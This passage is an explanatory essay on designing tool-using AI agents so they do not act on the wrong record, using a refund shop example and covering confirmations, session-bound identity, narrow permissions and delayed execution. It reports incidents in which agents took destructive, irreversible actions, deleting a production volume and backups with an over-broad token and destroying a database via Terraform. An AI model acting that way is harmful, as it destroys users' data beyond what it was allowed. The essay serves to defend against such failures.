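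How much the second design helps depends on which errors an agent makes. Suppose that in 10,000 refunds a model chooses the wrong customer 100 times and miscopies a number 50 times. Picking rows would prevent only the 50 copying errors. In the single-action test by Suresh Babu and Indukuri, most of the errors looked like reference errors, so picking rows would have prevented few of them.

The second design can also make the remaining errors harder to spot. If the model types Whitfield's account number with Moreno's $35, a program can block the payment because Whitfield is due $90. If the model picks Whitfield's row instead of Moreno's, the account and amount match, so the payment passes the same check. In this example, the shop owes Whitfield that money anyway, but if the tool closed accounts, the same mistake would close the wrong customer's account.

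Evidence for short labels comes mainly from BoundaryML's small test, in which Claude Haiku made far fewer errors with integers than with UUIDs. Short labels also have the drawback of short identifiers, since a wrong row number almost always matches a real row. A label such as "moreno-1" might be safer than "1" because the model could match it to the customer's name by spelling instead of relying on an arbitrary pairing, but nobody seems to have measured this.

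Row numbers also go out of date. If the agent runs a second search, or the software sorts the list again, row 1 may refer to a different person. The code then pays the wrong person even though the model picked the intended row, much as Terraform destroyed the wrong system because of an old state file. To prevent this, the software can give every search result a new label and record what each label referred to when the model received it.

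### Letting code carry the values

An agent often needs a value from one tool as an argument for the next. Normally the first tool's output goes into the model's context, and the model retypes the value. Anthropic offered an alternative in *Introducing Advanced Tool Use on the Claude Developer Platform*, published in late 2025. With programmatic tool calling, the model writes a short program that calls the tools, and values pass between them as variables. For the shop, the program might be:

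```
matches = find_customers(name="Alex Moreno")
customer = matches[0]
issue_refund(customer.account_number, customer.refund_due)
```

The model writes the customer's name but never the account number, so it can't miscopy a digit. Both values come from the same record, so their pairing no longer depends on the model's attention. This could help most with long identifiers. OpenAI found that Operator almost always read strings such as API keys and Bitcoin addresses off the screen instead of copying and pasting them, and made mistakes as a result. Those mistakes were partly errors of vision, so a model that reads text may make fewer.

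The program above uses `matches[0]`, which takes the first result however many there are, a flaw the model could easily introduce. With the search term "Alex", the program would select Moreno or Whitfield depending on the order of the database. The other match may never appear in the model's context, because the program can filter the results first. LiteLLM's *Anthropic Programmatic Tool Calling* presents this filtering as an advantage because it saves tokens, but it can recreate the problem that Zhao and colleagues found in a search tool that returned only the first match.

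The remedy is a line of code that stops the program unless the search returns exactly one match. It belongs inside `issue_refund` or the search tool, where the model can't leave it out. LiteLLM lists lower delay and fewer tokens as the benefits of programmatic calling, but neither shows that the wrong record is chosen less often. A mistake in a loop could also affect every customer on the list before the model sees any output.

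### Taking the customer from the session

Sometimes the software has already identified the account. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments they already have. In its example, the order number comes from an earlier menu, so the model calls `submit_refund()` with no arguments and the code adds the number.

The same approach works for a customer who has logged in to the shop's website. The refund tool takes the account from the login, whatever names and numbers the model has read, so the model cannot pay anyone else. This removes both retrieval errors and reference errors about the customer, which none of the previous safeguards does. With a login, the agents in Zhao and colleagues' retail test could not have opened a namesake's account.

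OpenAI reports no measured effect, but when the tool takes the customer's identity from the session, the model cannot supply the wrong one. The model can still choose the wrong order when a customer has several, so the tool should also take the order from the session when it can.

The shop's employee is a harder case because one login covers every customer. The software could set the target to the customer whose page the employee has open. But if the employee has moved on to Whitfield's record and types "refund his order" while thinking of Moreno, the code will lock in Whitfield as the target. Babu and Indukuri's lock on an agent's first choice had the same weakness.

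### Reading the record back

Before it pays, the agent can show the employee what it's about to do. Whether this helps depends on what the message contains. Few employees would notice an error in "Pay $35 to account 40781?" Workato's *User confirmation* guide tells developers who build agents on the company's platform to show readable values instead of internal codes.

Code must also fill in the name in the confirmation message by looking up the account in the pending call. Suppose the model correctly identifies the customer as Alex Moreno but retrieves Alex Whitfield's account number. If the model writes the message itself, the message will probably read "Refund Alex Moreno?" and the employee will agree. A lookup would show Alex Whitfield instead, which gives the employee a chance to stop the refund. The same check can expose a reference error, or a copying error that happens to produce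 a real account number.

Reading the record back can also help when a search returns only one of two customers named Alex, a case that the confidence gates described earlier can't catch. The person checking the record has information from outside the agent's context, such as the street where the customer lives. But if that person is the customer, reading out a full address could disclose someone else's data, so it is safer to read out only part of it.

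OpenAI reports that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%, but it doesn't explain how it arrived at that figure. On 607 tasks that involved risky actions, the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. This doesn't measure whether users notice the mistake when asked, and people who approve dozens of correct refunds a day may stop reading the names.

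Agents now ask for confirmation very reliably before financial transactions. By May 2025, OpenAI reported that Operator did so in every case in its test set. In OpenAI's July 2026 results, the three GPT-5.6 models scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on financial transactions. They scored only 0.93 or 0.94 on general confirmations, where GPT-5.2 had already scored 0.94.

For payments and deletions, it's better to put the pause in the tool than in the model's instructions. Yue's instruction to wait was only text in the context, and it was lost when the context ran out of room. If the tool won't run without the user's approval, the rule doesn't depend on the context. However, this stops unattended agents. On Workato's platform, a step that needs confirmation doesn't run when no user is present. Workato also advises against asking for confirmation before every lookup, since this adds work without preventing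 any meaningful risk.

### Narrow permissions

Permissions limit the damage whatever the model intends. They remain useful as models improve, because the improvement isn't steady. On a test of completing tasks without overwriting a user's changes, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoidance, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88, though OpenAI had stopped relying on extra cautionary prompts. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described Astra as significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to lose data or make unauthorised transactions.

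In the PocketOS case, a token that worked only in staging would have prevented the deletion. Crane writes that Railway, the company's hosting provider, offered no way to restrict tokens. Railway disputes this. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access. Either way, it makes sense for developers to test what a token can do before an agent can find it.

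Providers can block agents from running certain commands. According to Railway's current documentation, its command for deleting files from a volume will not run when an AI agent calls it. Grigorev went further and removed his agent's permission to run any commands. He now reviews every Terraform plan and runs it himself.

In the shop, the refund tool could be restricted to paying refunds that the database lists as due, once each, and could send any above $100 to a manager for approval. Of the eight example refunds, Nair's $120 and Fischer's $250 would need approval. The $100 limit caps the loss from a single mistake but doesn't stop the agent from confusing Moreno with Whitfield, since it needs permission to pay both. Permissions work best when the wrong target lies outside the task, as in the incidents above, and do little to prevent mix-ups between two records that the agent is allowed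 to change. None of these companies reports how many errors its restrictions prevented.

### Undo and delayed execution

An undo feature can reverse a wrong-target action even when nobody knows why the agent chose the wrong record, but only if it covers the interface the agent uses. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API, which the agent used, deleted them at once. On 1 May 2026, Railway (2026) announced that the API would also keep deleted volumes for 48 hours.

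Backups also have to be out of the agent's reach. At PocketOS, the deletion appeared to take the backups with it, and Crane first had to restore a three-month-old copy. Railway later recovered the data. Grigorev's automatic snapshots disappeared along with his database, and Amazon needed a full day to restore a snapshot he couldn't see. He now keeps backups outside Terraform's control, and every night a program restores one and runs a query on it to check that it works.

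A refund or an e-mail is harder to take back than a deletion because someone else receives it, but it can be delayed. The shop could hold each refund for a day before sending it to the bank, and let the employee cancel it in the meantime.

A delay helps only if someone notices the mistake before the delay ends. PocketOS and Grigorev found out quickly because their systems stopped working. When Whitfield gets Moreno's refund, nothing stops working, and Moreno may not complain for a week, well after a 48-hour delay has ended. A daily list of pending refunds, with each customer's name next to the employee's original request, would give someone a reason to check sooner. No one has published measurements of how many wrong-target actions people catch during such a delay.
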